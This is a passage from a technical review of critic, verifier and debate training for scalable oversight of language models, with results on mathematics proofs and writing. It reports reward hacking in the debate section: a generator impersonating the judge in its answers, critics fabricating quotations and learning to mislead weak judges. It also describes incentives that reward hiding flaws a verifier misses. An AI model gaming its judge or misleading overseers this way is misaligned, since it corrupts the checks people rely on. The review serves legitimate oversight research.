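| Mathematics | 66.3% | 82.5% | 90.6% | 86.6% |
| Chinese reading | 71.6% | 78.7% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| Figure puzzles | 65.0% | 75.0% | 79.7% | 78.1% |
| Civil service exam | 69.7% | 84.4% | 85.9% | 84.9% |

Most of the improvement disappears when effort is equal. One question is worth 1.6 percentage points, so the critique of a critique beat the best vote by more than one question only in mathematics. With another level of critique, accuracy was 67.2% in English and 93.8% in mathematics, compared with 63.3% and 91.2% for the best votes, a lead of two or three questions. People became more confident at higher levels, and they finished faster in four of the five tasks. These results are stronger evidence that the work gets easier than the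 accuracy figures are.

The experiment more relevant to oversight had people review an AI system that was better than them at the task. Two Qwen2.5 models wrote the answers and all the lower critiques, and a person gave only the final judgement. The table shows the person's accuracy, with its lead over the accuracy of the AI outputs under review in brackets.

| Task and AI model | Person alone | Critique | Critique of critique | One level higher |
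|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7B | 43.8% | 53.1% (+7.0) | 56.3% (+8.6) | 54.7% (+3.9) |
| Mathematics, 72B | 43.8% | 68.8% (+5.5) | 70.3% (+8.6) | 65.6% (+1.6) |
| English, 7B | 34.4% | 59.4% (+7.0) | 67.2% (+5.5) | 64.1% (−0.8) |
| English, 72B | 34.4% | 67.2% (+1.6) | 64.1% (−1.6) | 71.9% (+3.9) |

People who could answer fewer than half of the questions alone usually improved on the AI's judgement, which is what scalable oversight needs. Accuracy rose most when people first saw the AI's answers. In three of the four cases, it peaked at the critique of a critique and fell by one to three questions at the next level. In the fourth case it rose at that level, and differences this small could easily be chance. There is no sign here that a longer chain keeps helping.

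When AI models did all the reviewing, the chain mostly passed errors along. If both outputs under review were wrong, Qwen2.5-14B found the right answer less than 2% of the time at every level. If one was right and one wrong, it did so 52% to 56% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. A loop made only of such critics would have little chance of correcting a shared mistake.

In *DeepCritic*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) attribute weak critiques of mathematics to models' tendency to repeat the solution's reasoning and then approve it. They had a 72B Qwen model criticise each step of a solution, then criticise its own critique or check the step by another method. They kept only the solutions for which this second critique agreed with human labels on every step. In that data, the model had first approved 565 of 4,100 wrong steps, and the second critique corrected all of them. Because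 of the filtering, these numbers don't show how often the second critique made a verdict worse. A 7B model trained on these selected critiques, and then by reinforcement learning, became better than GPT-4o at locating errors.

### Critiques written with a correct solution in view

A model can also write its own training critiques if it sees a correct solution first. *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls this method SCRIT and starts with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which often approved wrong solutions when it had nothing to compare them with.

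1. Seven models write solutions to 452,000 mathematics problems, and a comparison of final answers sorts the solutions into right and wrong.
2. The 72B model reads a correct solution, then criticises another solution to the same problem step by step and writes a corrected version.
3. The 72B model judges the corrected version, and the critique stays in the training set only if the model finds no errors in it.
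4. The 72B model trains to produce the critique and correction without seeing the correct solution.

About half of the 665,000 critiques passed the third step, and Tang and colleagues trained on 170,000 of them. Their main test measures how often the model reaches a correct answer after criticising a given solution.

| Solutions under review | Before | After SCRIT |
|---|---|---|
| All wrong | 39.7% | 50.0% |
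| Half right, half wrong | 57.7% | 62.1% |
| The original model's own | 61.7% | 62.9% |

On a separate test of locating errors, the model's F1 score, which balances its accuracy on right and wrong solutions, rose from 37.8% to 45.0%. The gain was much smaller on the original model's own solutions, which matter most if the model is to improve by criticising itself.

The correct solutions account for most of the benefit. When Tang and colleagues trained on critiques written without correct solutions, average accuracy after criticism levelled off at 55.1%, compared with 58.3% for SCRIT and 53.0% before training. The error-location score barely moved, reaching 38.7%. They also had a model plant bugs, as McAleese and colleagues' contractors had done, but accuracy fell to 49.0%. The model's bugs were simple and repetitive, mostly arithmetic slips and confused variables, so they did not prepare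 the critic well for real mistakes.

Tang and colleagues repeated the process for three rounds, starting each round from the critic trained in the previous one. Both measures improved every time, though they don't give the size of the gains in the paper's discussion. Every round reused the original collection of solutions, so the critic never faced an improving generator. Each round also kept the sorted solutions as references. SCRIT needs problems with known answers but no human-written critiques.

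### A critic that adapts to the writer

Creative writing has no answer key, so one way to assess a critique is to see whether it helps the generator revise its work. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (Kim, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026) argues that whether a critique helps depends on the generator as well as the critique. In one example, the generator, Qwen3-8B, revised a martial-arts story. An 8B critic asked for a rival and a stronger mentor, and the generator largely added them. A 32B critic asked it to rework the symbolism, motives, climax and ending together. A judge rated the larger critic's advice higher, but the generator followed only scattered parts of it.

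Their reward, called TAIScore, therefore covers the whole exchange. A judge model, GPT-OSS-120B, is given the instruction, the first draft, the critique and the revision. It assigns a single score from 1 to 10 based on whether the critique identifies a real weakness, whether the generator followed it, whether that aspect improved and whether the text still fits the instruction. The critic is therefore rewarded for helping the generator, unlike critics trained to win against it.

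The critic writes four critiques of the same draft, and the generator revises the draft under each. If the four scores are $r_1,\dots,r_4$, each critique's training signal is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

With scores of 4, 6, 6 and 8, the signals are about −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4, so the critic learns to write more critiques like the fourth and fewer like the first. The draft and the generator are the same in all four cases, so neither can explain the difference in scores.

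Kim and colleagues alternate this critic training with training for the generator. The updated critic critiques the generator's new drafts, and a judge that can't see the critiques selects revisions that improve on the drafts. The generator then trains on these pairs of drafts and revisions using DPO. Each of the three rounds uses 2,000 prompts for the critic and 2,000 pairs for the generator.

The argument for updating the critic is that a better generator no longer makes the mistakes the critic learned to catch, and can follow advice that used to be too hard. Kim and colleagues compared an updated critic with critics that stayed fixed while the generator trained. Every generator below is Qwen3-8B, and each one except the untrained generator was trained on 6,000 pairs in total.

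| Source of the critiques | Creative writing | Quality of research reports |
|---|---|---|
| No training of the generator | 72.33 | 81.89 |
| Untrained 120B critic | 75.41 | 82.51 |
| 8B critic, rewarded only for plausible critiques | 75.18 | 82.32 |
| 8B critic, rewarded only for better revisions | 75.63 | 82.38 |
| 8B critic, full reward, trained once | 75.96 | 82.63 |
| 8B critic, full reward, updated every round | 76.72 | 83.15 |

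Updating the critic gave the best result on both tasks. In a blind test on 50 writing prompts, human readers preferred the generator with the updated critic on 36 and the one with the critic trained once on 5. On the writing benchmark, however, the untrained 120B critic had already produced 70% of the total gain.

The content of the critiques mattered. In a test before any training of the generator, critiques matched to their prompts raised the average writing score by 2.78 points. Asking for a second draft without a critique raised it by 0.97, and critiques taken from other prompts raised it by 0.55. A critic trained to help a smaller model was also less useful to Qwen3-8B than one trained to help Qwen3-8B itself, which supports the idea that a critic can become less useful as the generator changes.

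The main comparison doesn't isolate that effect, though. With the critic trained once, the generator also trained only once, on revisions of its original drafts. With the updated critic, the generator trained three times and wrote fresh drafts each round, so some of the extra 0.76 points on creative writing could come from the fresh drafts. Another run with three rounds of fresh drafts and an unchanging critic would separate the effect of the drafts from that of updating the critic. Kim and colleagues also report only the final scores, so it is unclear whether the gains were growing or fading by the third round.

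The loop still uses a frozen judge, GPT-OSS-120B, to score the critiques and select the generator's training pairs in every round, so the critic and the generator can both learn to exploit its biases. As a check, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 800 revisions with the same instructions, and the two judges agreed on 77.9% of the comparisons in which both had a preference. But those revisions came from an untrained critic, so the check doesn't show whether the critic learns to exploit GPT-OSS-120B's biases during training.

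### A weak critic for a stronger model

In scalable oversight, the critic may be weaker than the generator. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* that even if a weak model couldn't solve a problem itself, it can still point in a useful direction, for example by suggesting that the answer has missed a condition.

They first tested this without training. Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, answered each question, received a critique from a related 3.8-billion-parameter model and revised its answer. Its accuracy rose from 61.6% to 72.1% on IFEval, the test of explicit instructions, but only from 50.5% to 52.0% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

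Much of the IFEval gain may come from having a second try. Jin and colleagues also took critiques that had turned a right answer into a wrong one and paired them with other answers to the same question. With 16 attempts, Phi-4 succeeded at least once on 77.8% of IFEval prompts without critiques, 90.8% with ordinary critiques and 88.0% with the harmful ones. But on GPQA Diamond, the harmful critiques gave no benefit.

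Their training method, on-policy critique distillation, tries to make the improvement permanent. In each round, the strong model writes eight answers to every question, the weak model criticises them, and the strong model revises them. A critique survives only if it passes two filters: the revised answer must be correct, and the critique must be relevant and useful under a rubric. The strong model then trains to behave without the critique as it would with it. For a question $x$, an answer $y$ and a critique $f$, the loss adds up

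$$\mathrm{KL}\Big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\;\Big\|\;\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,f,y_{<t})\Big)$$

over every position $t$ in the answer, where $y_{<t}$ is the text so far and the right-hand distribution is held fixed. If the critique "check the boundary case" makes the model less likely to write a hasty conclusion, training lowers the probability of that conclusion even when nobody has given the advice.

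On IFEval, Phi-4's average accuracy rose from 61.6% to 68.1% partway through the first pass over the training prompts. It fell to 64.8% early in the second pass, then recovered to 68.7% by the end. Results on science questions were less stable. Jin and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with critiques from a 1.7B model on 129 questions and tested it on 121 others. Accuracy rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7% after six passes, then fell to 39.3% after ten. The peak is the highest of ten noisy scores on a small test set, so it probably overstates the real gain.

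Requiring the revised answer to be correct also limits what the experiment can show about oversight. Jin and colleagues aim at settings where reliable labels may not exist, but this filter needs an answer key or a program that checks the answer. It removes any critique that led the strong model to a wrong answer, an error that a weak overseer might not notice. If the weak model had to judge the revisions itself, some of those misleading critiques would stay in the training data.

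The filter can also credit a critique that had no effect, because it doesn't require the first answer to have been wrong. The rubric should remove some of these cases. A second run could measure the weak critic's contribution by applying the same correctness filter to revisions made without critiques. The weak model stays fixed, so its critiques change only because the strong model gives it new answers to criticise.

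## A proof writer and a proof checker trained in turn

A program can't grade a proof by comparing a final answer with a key, so training a model to write proofs in ordinary English requires a verifier that can read them. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) built the verifier and a proof generator from the same language model and trained them in turn. The verifier's scores train the generator, and the generator's new proofs, which are harder to check, then train the verifier.

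### Training the verifier

Shao and colleagues at the Chinese developer DeepSeek collected 17,503 problems from Art of Problem Solving, a website for competition mathematics. They had an earlier DeepSeek model write proofs and revise them several times. Mathematicians then scored a random sample of the proofs, giving 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a sound proof with minor errors or gaps, and 0 to a proof with a fatal error.

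The verifier reads a problem and a proof, with no reference solution, then lists the flaws it finds and gives a score. If $s$ is the expert's score and $s'$ the verifier's, the verifier earns

$$R_{\text{score}}=1-|s'-s|$$

as long as its output follows the required format.

A verifier can earn this reward without finding the real error in a proof. Suppose line four divides by a number that may be zero, and the expert gives the proof 0. A verifier that also gives it 0, but objects to a valid step in line nine, earns the full reward even though its objection is useless to anyone trying to repair the proof.

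To close the loophole, Shao and colleagues added meta-verification, a second check on whether the reported flaws exist and justify the score. Experts rated a set of the verifier's analyses, and a meta-verifier trained to match their ratings. The verifier's reward then became

$$R_V=R_{\text{format}}\cdot R_{\text{score}}\cdot R_{\text{meta}}$$

where $R_{\text{meta}}$ is the meta-verifier's rating. An analysis whose flaws are all invented should have an $R_{\text{meta}}$ of 0 and earn nothing, even if the score is right.

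The average quality of the verifier's analyses, as rated by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96. That rating was part of the reward, so 0.96 is a proxy score. The verifier's scores for proofs did not become more accurate, so the gain was in its explanations.

Meta-verification also catches only false alarms, not missed flaws, because the meta-verifier is instructed to accept any analysis that reports no errors, even if the proof contains obvious ones. A missed flaw lowers the verifier's reward only through $R_{\text{score}}$, which requires a correct label for the proof.

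### Rewarding the generator's self-assessment

When Shao and colleagues asked the generator to write a proof and assess it in one response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. They therefore rewarded the assessment as well as the proof:

$$R=R_{\text{format}}\cdot\big(0.76\,R_Y+0.24\,R_Z\big)$$

Here $R_Y$ is the verifier's score for the proof. $R_Z$ is the product of two terms: how close the generator's own score comes to the verifier's, and the meta-verification rating of its self-assessment. For a correctly formatted response, the formula gives these rewards:

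| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's self-assessment | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Scores itself 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | Scores itself 0.5 and names the real flaws | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | Scores itself 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | Scores itself 0 and names the real flaws | 0.24 |
| 0 | Scores itself 1 | 0.00 |

A correct proof gets the highest reward, but a generator that can't find one still gets more reward if it reports what is wrong with its attempt. This is useful for oversight, because a person could learn about a flaw from the generator itself.

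The incentive reverses when the verifier misses a flaw. Suppose the verifier gives a wrong proof a score of 1. A generator that also gives the proof a 1 earns the full reward, while one that reports the fatal flaw and gives the proof a 0 earns 0.76. Training then discourages the generator from pointing out the errors that the verifier misses.

### From one round to the next

Each round trains the verifier first. The generator starts from the verifier's weights and trains on proof writing. Shao and colleagues then fine-tune a model on selected examples of both proof checking and proof writing, and the next round's verifier starts from this combined model. The next verifier can therefore inherit anything the generator has learned about mathematics. The generator and verifier have separate weights while the generator trains, which avoids the collapse into always answering yes that Dash and colleagues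 saw when one set of weights did both jobs at once.

The next verifier also needs correct labels for the new proofs. Experts supplied these at first, with the help of the verifier's analyses, but the work became slower as errors grew subtler. Shao and colleagues eventually automated it:

1. The verifier analyses each proof $n$ times.
2. Whenever an analysis reports a flaw, the model carries out $m$ meta-verifications of it. The analysis counts as valid if a majority confirm the flaw.
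3. If at least $k$ valid analyses agree on the lowest score that any analysis gave, that score becomes the label.
4. If no analysis reports a valid flaw, the label is 1. Any other proof goes to an expert or out of the dataset.

This procedure replaced human labels entirely in the last two rounds. Shao and colleagues write that its labels "aligned well with expert judgments" in quality checks, but they give no figures.

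### What repeated checking can find

The case for this procedure rests on a simple calculation. If one check finds a flaw with probability $p$, and the checks are independent, then $N$ checks find it at least once with probability

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

| Chance that one check finds the flaw | Chance that 64 checks find it |
|---|---|
| 10% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 47% |
| 0.1% | 6% |
| 0 | 0 |

With $p=0.1$, the verifier usually misses the flaw in a single check, but 64 checks almost always find it. Training on the resulting label can then teach the next verifier to find in one check what used to take dozens, without any new human input.

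False alarms accumulate the same way. If each check has a 2% chance of reporting a flaw in a correct proof, 64 checks will raise at least one false alarm for 73% of correct proofs. If meta-verification removes 95% of the false alarms, that falls to 6%. The procedure therefore depends on the model being better at checking a stated flaw than at finding one, which is plausible and fits the experiments on critiques in other tasks.

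The last row of the table shows the method's limit. Extra checks can keep the verifier ahead of the generator on flaws it sometimes detects, but if it can't detect a flaw at all, no number of checks will find it, and the proof gets a label of 1. The next verifier is then trained to accept such proofs, and the generator is trained to write more of them. The two fully automated rounds no longer had expert labels to correct these mistakes.

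### Rejecting a proof on a single objection

Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested repeated checking in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*. Under pessimistic verification, a proof fails if any of several checks finds a flaw. The alternative, a majority vote, works badly for subtle errors. If each of 64 checks has a 10% chance of finding the flaw, about six will find it on average, and the proof will pass. On 300 human-graded olympiad proofs, voting made almost no difference to accuracy, while the pessimistic rule kept improving as the number of checks increased.

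Huang and colleagues got better results by changing what each check examines. Their progressive method checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and stops as soon as it finds an error. With up to seven checks by GPT-5-mini, the share of wrong proofs caught rose from about 68% to 84%, but the share of correct proofs accepted fell from 92% to 86%.

Part of that fall came from mistakes in the human grades. Huang and colleagues reviewed 20 proofs that graders had marked correct but GPT-5 had rejected, and found critical errors in nine and minor errors in another nine. For the much smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 of the 20 objections were nonsense. A strict rule therefore depends on how sound the checker's objections are, and with a weak checker it would fill a training set with false labels.

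### Who graded the results

DeepSeekMath-V2 solved five of six problems on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), which is gold-medal level. It also reached gold-medal level on China's 2024 national olympiad, solving four problems and part of a fifth. On the 2024 Putnam, a North American contest for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90. Mathematical experts, rather than the contests' official graders, graded these proofs, as well as those for a benchmark called IMO-ProofBench.

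DeepSeekMath-V2's own verifier graded the other two experiments. In one, the model outperformed GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 problems of national high-school standard. In the other, its proofs of problems shortlisted for the 2024 IMO improved over up to seven revisions. This grading favours the model's proof generator, which was trained to score well with the same verifier. Both experiments also used majority votes, which tend to pass proofs with subtle flaws.

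The expert grades are evidence that the verifier works well, as well as the generator. In each contest, the model kept a pool of candidate proofs, checked each one 64 times and revised the best. It stopped when a proof passed every check or after 16 iterations. The proofs of all 20 fully solved problems passed all 64 checks. On the other four problems, the model usually identified the real flaws in its own proofs. These results are encouraging, but 24 problems are too few to estimate how often a wrong proof would pass.

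The contest scores reflect both training and this search, and the search alone can have a large effect. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports that a smaller model's score on the harder half of IMO-ProofBench rose from 40.7 to 53.4 over five rounds of checking and revision, with no change in its weights.

Shao and colleagues evaluated only the final generator. They don't report how the generator or verifier improved from round to round, or compare the full loop with one that froze the verifier after the first round. They therefore don't test their claim that "each component drives the other forward". Their results show that a system built this way can become very good, but not how much the repeated rounds contributed.

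### A verifier tested piece by piece

*ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the missing comparisons, but only for the verifier. Its verifier is a 35-billion-parameter model trained on about 2,000 expert annotations of university-level proofs. Its meta-verifier has an advantage over DeepSeek's because it compares each of the verifier's analyses with an expert's analysis of the same proof, so it can lower the reward when the verifier misses a flaw as well as when it invents one.

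Kong and colleagues added one component at a time and tested the verdicts on 94 proofs kept out of training. Balanced F1 combines the first two columns.

| Verifier | Right proofs accepted | Wrong proofs rejected | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 76.1% | 51.6% | 61.5% |
| Reward for the verdict only | 65.5% | 67.3% | 66.4% |
| Reward for the explanation too | 66.1% | 72.1% | 69.0% |
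| More expert labels on difficult proofs | 56.8% | 79.8% | 66.4% |
| About 1,200 repaired proofs as correct examples | 81.4% | 77.0% | 79.1% |
| Eight checks, all of which must pass | 79.4% | 85.0% | 82.1% |
| GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting, for comparison | 63.2% | 80.0% | 70.6% |

Rewarding explanations improved the verdicts slightly, by no more than five proofs. The largest gain came from balancing the training data. Most of the difficult proofs the experts had graded were wrong, so the verifier had learned to reject proofs too often.

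The verifier's repeated checks are far from independent, as the row for eight checks shows. A single check rejected 77% of wrong proofs. If every wrong proof had that chance of failing each check, fewer than one in 100,000 would pass all eight, but 15% did. By the same logic, eight independent checks would have accepted only 19% of right proofs, but the real checks accepted 79%. The verifier mostly repeats its first verdict, as Song and colleagues found for models that mark their own answers. Most wrong proofs that pass one check will therefore pass many more.

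Kong and colleagues also tested whether models that write better proofs check them better, since the argument for compounding depends on this. They compared 11 models on 31 problems from doctoral qualifying exams. Better proof writers tended to be stricter checkers. Skill at writing proofs had a rank correlation of 0.78 with rejecting wrong proofs, but −0.49 with accepting right ones and only 0.21 with overall checking performance. On the full set of 888 proofs, GPT-5.5 wrongly rejected 95, nearly all for trivial omissions or matters of notation.

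It also rejected 73% of the wrong proofs, but only 55% when Kong and colleagues counted only rejections whose reasons agreed with the experts'. The loophole that Shao and colleagues closed is therefore common in practice. Comparisons between models from different developers can't show how one model's checking changes during training, and no generator trained against Kong and colleagues' verifier.

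### Later systems

Several developers have since adopted parts of the cycle. In *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling*, Li, Zhan and colleagues (2026) used the finished DeepSeekMath-V2 as a judge to train a much smaller generator. They warn that rewards from a judge are "more vulnerable to judge artifacts" than rewards from an answer key, so they replace garbled or repetitive responses before judging. With repeated checking and revision, their model scored 35 out of 42 on the 2025 IMO. MiniMax's *MaxProof* describes a similar approach that combines a trained verifier, training in proof repair and search at inference time.

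Evidence of cheating in these systems is limited so far. *QED-Nano* (2026) reports a manual review of some proofs written by a small model. The review found no clear sign that the model was exploiting its grader, Gemini 3 Pro, though the grader occasionally scored proofs slightly higher than the human reviewer did.

The official graders of the 2026 IMO gave full marks to all six proofs by dots-note-3.0, a model from the Chinese company Xiaohongshu. According to 机器之心's *AI首次拿下IMO官方满分金牌，背后藏着一套自我纠错机制* (2026), the model writes, checks and revises its proofs in ordinary language, with some help from Python. The article doesn't explain how the company trained the model to check proofs, so we can learn little about repeated training from the score.

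Nvidia's entry in the same contest gives the most detailed account of repeated checking. In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) largely followed DeepSeek's reward for the generator but dropped the self-assessment part, cutting its weight from 0.24 to 0 and raising the proof score's weight from 0.76 to 1. They combined three versions of one model: the general release, a version trained by reinforcement learning to write proofs, and a version fine-tuned on another model's proofs and checks. A proof passed only if the two specialised versions each checked it eight times and gave it full marks every time.

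The system scored 30 out of 42, one point above the gold threshold. Its own verifier and a separate jury of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 had each estimated a score of about 32, because they overrated its proofs for the two hardest problems. Moshkov and colleagues call this a shared blind spot. But the unanimous rule worked well in the contest, since all four proofs that passed it received full marks and the two that didn't received one point each.

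Moshkov and colleagues also tested different rules on 300 proofs from practice problems, with the jury's marks as the reference.

| Checks that must all pass | Wrong proofs accepted | Right proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 8 by the general version | 31.6% | 22.8% |
| 8 by the proof-writing version | 12.4% | 64.2% |
| 8 by the fine-tuned version | 4.5% | 69.1% |
| 8 by each specialised version | 1.1% | 81.3% |
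| 8 by each of the three versions | 1.1% | 82.9% |

Training a model only to write proofs made it a much stricter checker, which matches the correlations that Kong and colleagues found. The fine-tuned version accepted eight wrong proofs. Checks by the proof-writing version, which misses different errors, removed six of them. The general version is lenient, and its eight checks would have removed only two.

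The rule rejects most correct proofs, but in a contest this usually only delays the search, because the system can revise a rejected proof or still submit it at the end. These rejections would be a serious problem for someone who needed a verdict on one particular proof.

Two imperfect proofs passed all 24 checks. One had a minor gap and received 6 out of 7 from the jury. The other received 0 because it relied on a symmetry that doesn't hold. An explicit counterexample refutes its conclusion. Under DeepSeek's automatic labelling, a proof like this would have entered the next round's training data as correct. More such cases may have gone unnoticed in the practice problems, since the jury that supplied the reference marks had overrated proofs in the contest.

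## A critic trained to argue against the generator

In debate training, a generator proposes an answer, a critic argues that the answer is wrong, and a weaker judge reads both and decides. The critic is rewarded for winning the argument, so the method needs no grades, whereas DeepSeek's verifier learned from expert grades before it could produce its own labels. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate training in a 2018 paper, and Leike and colleagues borrowed that paper's complexity argument for recursive reward modelling.

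Many experiments since then have used debate only to help a judge reach a single verdict. In August 2026, Google DeepMind reported using debate to train a large model (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*). In a post with the same title, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain that a developer would deploy only the generator's first answer and discard the rest of the debate. They compare the critic to an attorney who argues one side whatever the facts. The critic may even lie, as long as the generator's answers improve.

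### Why an opponent might protect the judge

Let $r$ be the share of the judge's votes that accept the answer. The generator's reward is $r$ and the critic's is $1-r$. If the judge accepts the answer in six votes out of eight, the generator gets 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

Suppose a generator can write plain solutions, which are correct 70% of the time, or confident bluffs, which are correct 50% of the time. Without a critic, the judge accepts 80% of correct plain solutions, 30% of wrong plain solutions and 90% of all bluffs. When a critic points out real errors, the judge accepts only 10% of wrong plain solutions and 20% of wrong bluffs.

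| | Plain solutions | Bluffs |
|---|---|---|
| Share that are right | 70% | 50% |
| Average reward, judge alone | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| Average reward, judge with critic | 0.59 | 0.55 |

Training without the critic pushes the generator towards bluffing, but with the critic a plain solution earns a slightly higher reward than a bluff. A critic built from the same model as the generator should also be capable enough to detect its bluffs, and unlike a frozen judge, it can keep learning as new ones appear.

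But the critic is rewarded just as much for talking the judge out of a right answer. Debate therefore depends on real errors being easier to demonstrate than invented ones. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) makes this dependence explicit in its outline of how a developer might argue that an AI research agent won't sabotage its work. Two of the argument's four main claims are that training has made the agent good at debate, and that an agent good at debate is mostly honest.

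Most of the theory shows that honest strategies win when both sides play well, but not that training would find them. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies what debaters can learn from a series of questions when they see only the judge's verdicts, not the true answers. In some cases, opposed debaters can't learn the right answers, while cooperating debaters learn them after a fixed number of mistakes.

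Lechner and colleagues also prove that a few wrong verdicts can cause many more mistakes by the learner. For some problems, the best learner makes $d$ mistakes with a perfect judge but at least on the order of $dk$ when the judge gets $k$ rounds wrong. Leaving out constants, if $d$ is 10 and the judge errs on 20 of 1,000 questions (2%), the learner errs on about 200 (20%). In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the labels, its error rate would approach 2%. These worst cases show that debate offers no general protection from a fallible judge, but they don't show that it fails in practice.

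### Debate training on competition mathematics

Kenton and colleagues trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on problems similar to those in the AIME contest. The same model played generator and critic under different instructions and trained in both roles at once. It could reason privately before writing the text that the other side and the judge would see. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a weaker model that stayed frozen. It had no answer key and voted eight times on whether the generator's final answer was correct.

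Flash Lite solved about 66% of the problems on its own. The generator started slightly below that level and soon passed it. Kenton and colleagues had the true answers but used them only to measure progress, except in one comparison run that trained on them directly.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

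Debate closed 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the true answers. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.9%, but they acknowledge this is overconfident because their calculation treats several answers to the same problem as independent. They also pooled three runs with the judge alone and four debate runs with slightly different settings, and had only one run with true answers.

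After the peak, accuracy fell with the judge alone while the reward kept rising, which is the usual pattern of overoptimisation, but with debate accuracy stayed near its peak. A developer without ground truth can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so this stability matters more than 2 extra points.

Kenton and colleagues tracked the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth. If $a$ is the share of answers that are right, $q$ the share that the judge accepts, and $J$ once more the difference between its acceptance rates for right and wrong answers, then

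$$\mathrm{MCC}=J\,\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{q(1-q)}}$$

Suppose 70 of 100 answers are right, and the judge accepts 63 of them and 12 of the 30 wrong ones, for an MCC of 0.53. If it later accepts 68 right answers and 27 wrong ones, the average reward rises from 0.75 to 0.95, and the share of correct verdicts falls only from 81% to 71%. But the MCC drops to 0.15, because the judge now accepts almost every answer. In the experiment, when the judge worked alone, its MCC fell steadily, but with debate it stayed stable for much longer.

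In the transcripts, the generator trained without a critic learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or an opposing debater. About 90% of its answers contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, the generator didn't use these tricks in its answers late in training, though it still took unjustified shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

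Tricks of this kind carry over easily to new problems. Kenton and colleagues found that rewards on new problems stayed much closer to rewards on training problems when a judge assigned them than when they were based on the true answers. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar from one question to the next, while mathematical skills are more specific. A few exploitable problems in a training set could therefore teach a habit that affects answers to all the other problems.

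Part of debate's stability may come from slower training. For the debate runs, Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter and used only about half of each batch to train the generator's solutions. Both changes would delay overoptimisation even if the critic did nothing. A run with the judge alone and the same two reductions would show how much of the benefit comes from the critic.

### A weaker judge and a chance to reply

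To see whether debate helps more when the judge can't solve the problems, Kenton and colleagues stopped the judge, Flash Lite, from reasoning privately and limited its verdicts to fewer than 50 words. Without a critic, the generator soon exploited this weakened judge. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for longer, and letting the generator reply to the critique helped further. With the reply, the weakened judge produced nearly the same accuracy as the standard judge had with a critique alone. The reply gave no advantage with the standard judge, which already stayed reliable with just the critique.

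The arguments were poor. The critic often made up quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the generator had misread the problem. The generator responded with bold type, capital letters and accusations. These exchanges produced better training signals even though a human reader would find the arguments hard to trust, which supports Brown-Cohen and Kenton's decision to keep only the first answer.

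Kenton and colleagues also instructed the generator to give wrong answers, and in some runs told the critic to mislead the judge. Training overrode the generator's instruction, and accuracy recovered to about its usual peak. They call this a mild test, since a prompt is much easier to override than a goal the model has learned. Similarly, a critic instructed to confirm correct solutions learned to attack them anyway, because training never rewarded agreement.

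### How the critic learns to fool the judge

These results depended on a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words on each critique. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that accuracy then collapsed. Kenton and colleagues expect critics to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them. But the limit also prevents the critic from fully explaining some real errors, which take more than 150 words to explain.

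The reward helps explain why, because the critic can earn more by misleading the judge. If a share $a$ of the answers are right, a critic that exposes every error and never misleads the judge earns an average reward of $1-a$. If it also tricks the judge into rejecting one in ten right answers, its average reward rises by $0.1a$.

| Answers that are right | Honest critic | Added by the trick |
|---|---|---|
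| 75% | 0.25 | 0.075 |
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.095 |

As the generator improves, more of the critic's reward has to come from misleading the judge. The trick adds less than a third to the critic's reward when the generator is 75% accurate, but nearly triples that reward when the generator is 95% accurate.

In an experiment that Kenton and colleagues discuss as concurrent work, Wells and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on MATH problems, which it could already mostly solve, with a weaker Llama model as the judge. The generator's accuracy rose, but the critic learned to condemn every solution emphatically, and the judge increasingly rejected correct ones. In a longer version of the debate, the critic began by agreeing with the solution and attacked it only in the last turn, when the generator could no longer reply.

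The generator can still improve under these conditions. Suppose the judge comes to accept only 10% of right answers and 2% of wrong ones. Its $J$ is still positive, at 0.08, so training still favours right answers under Rad and colleagues' theory. But the judge now rejects nine in ten right answers, so the generator can become more capable while the judge becomes almost useless for checking a particular answer.

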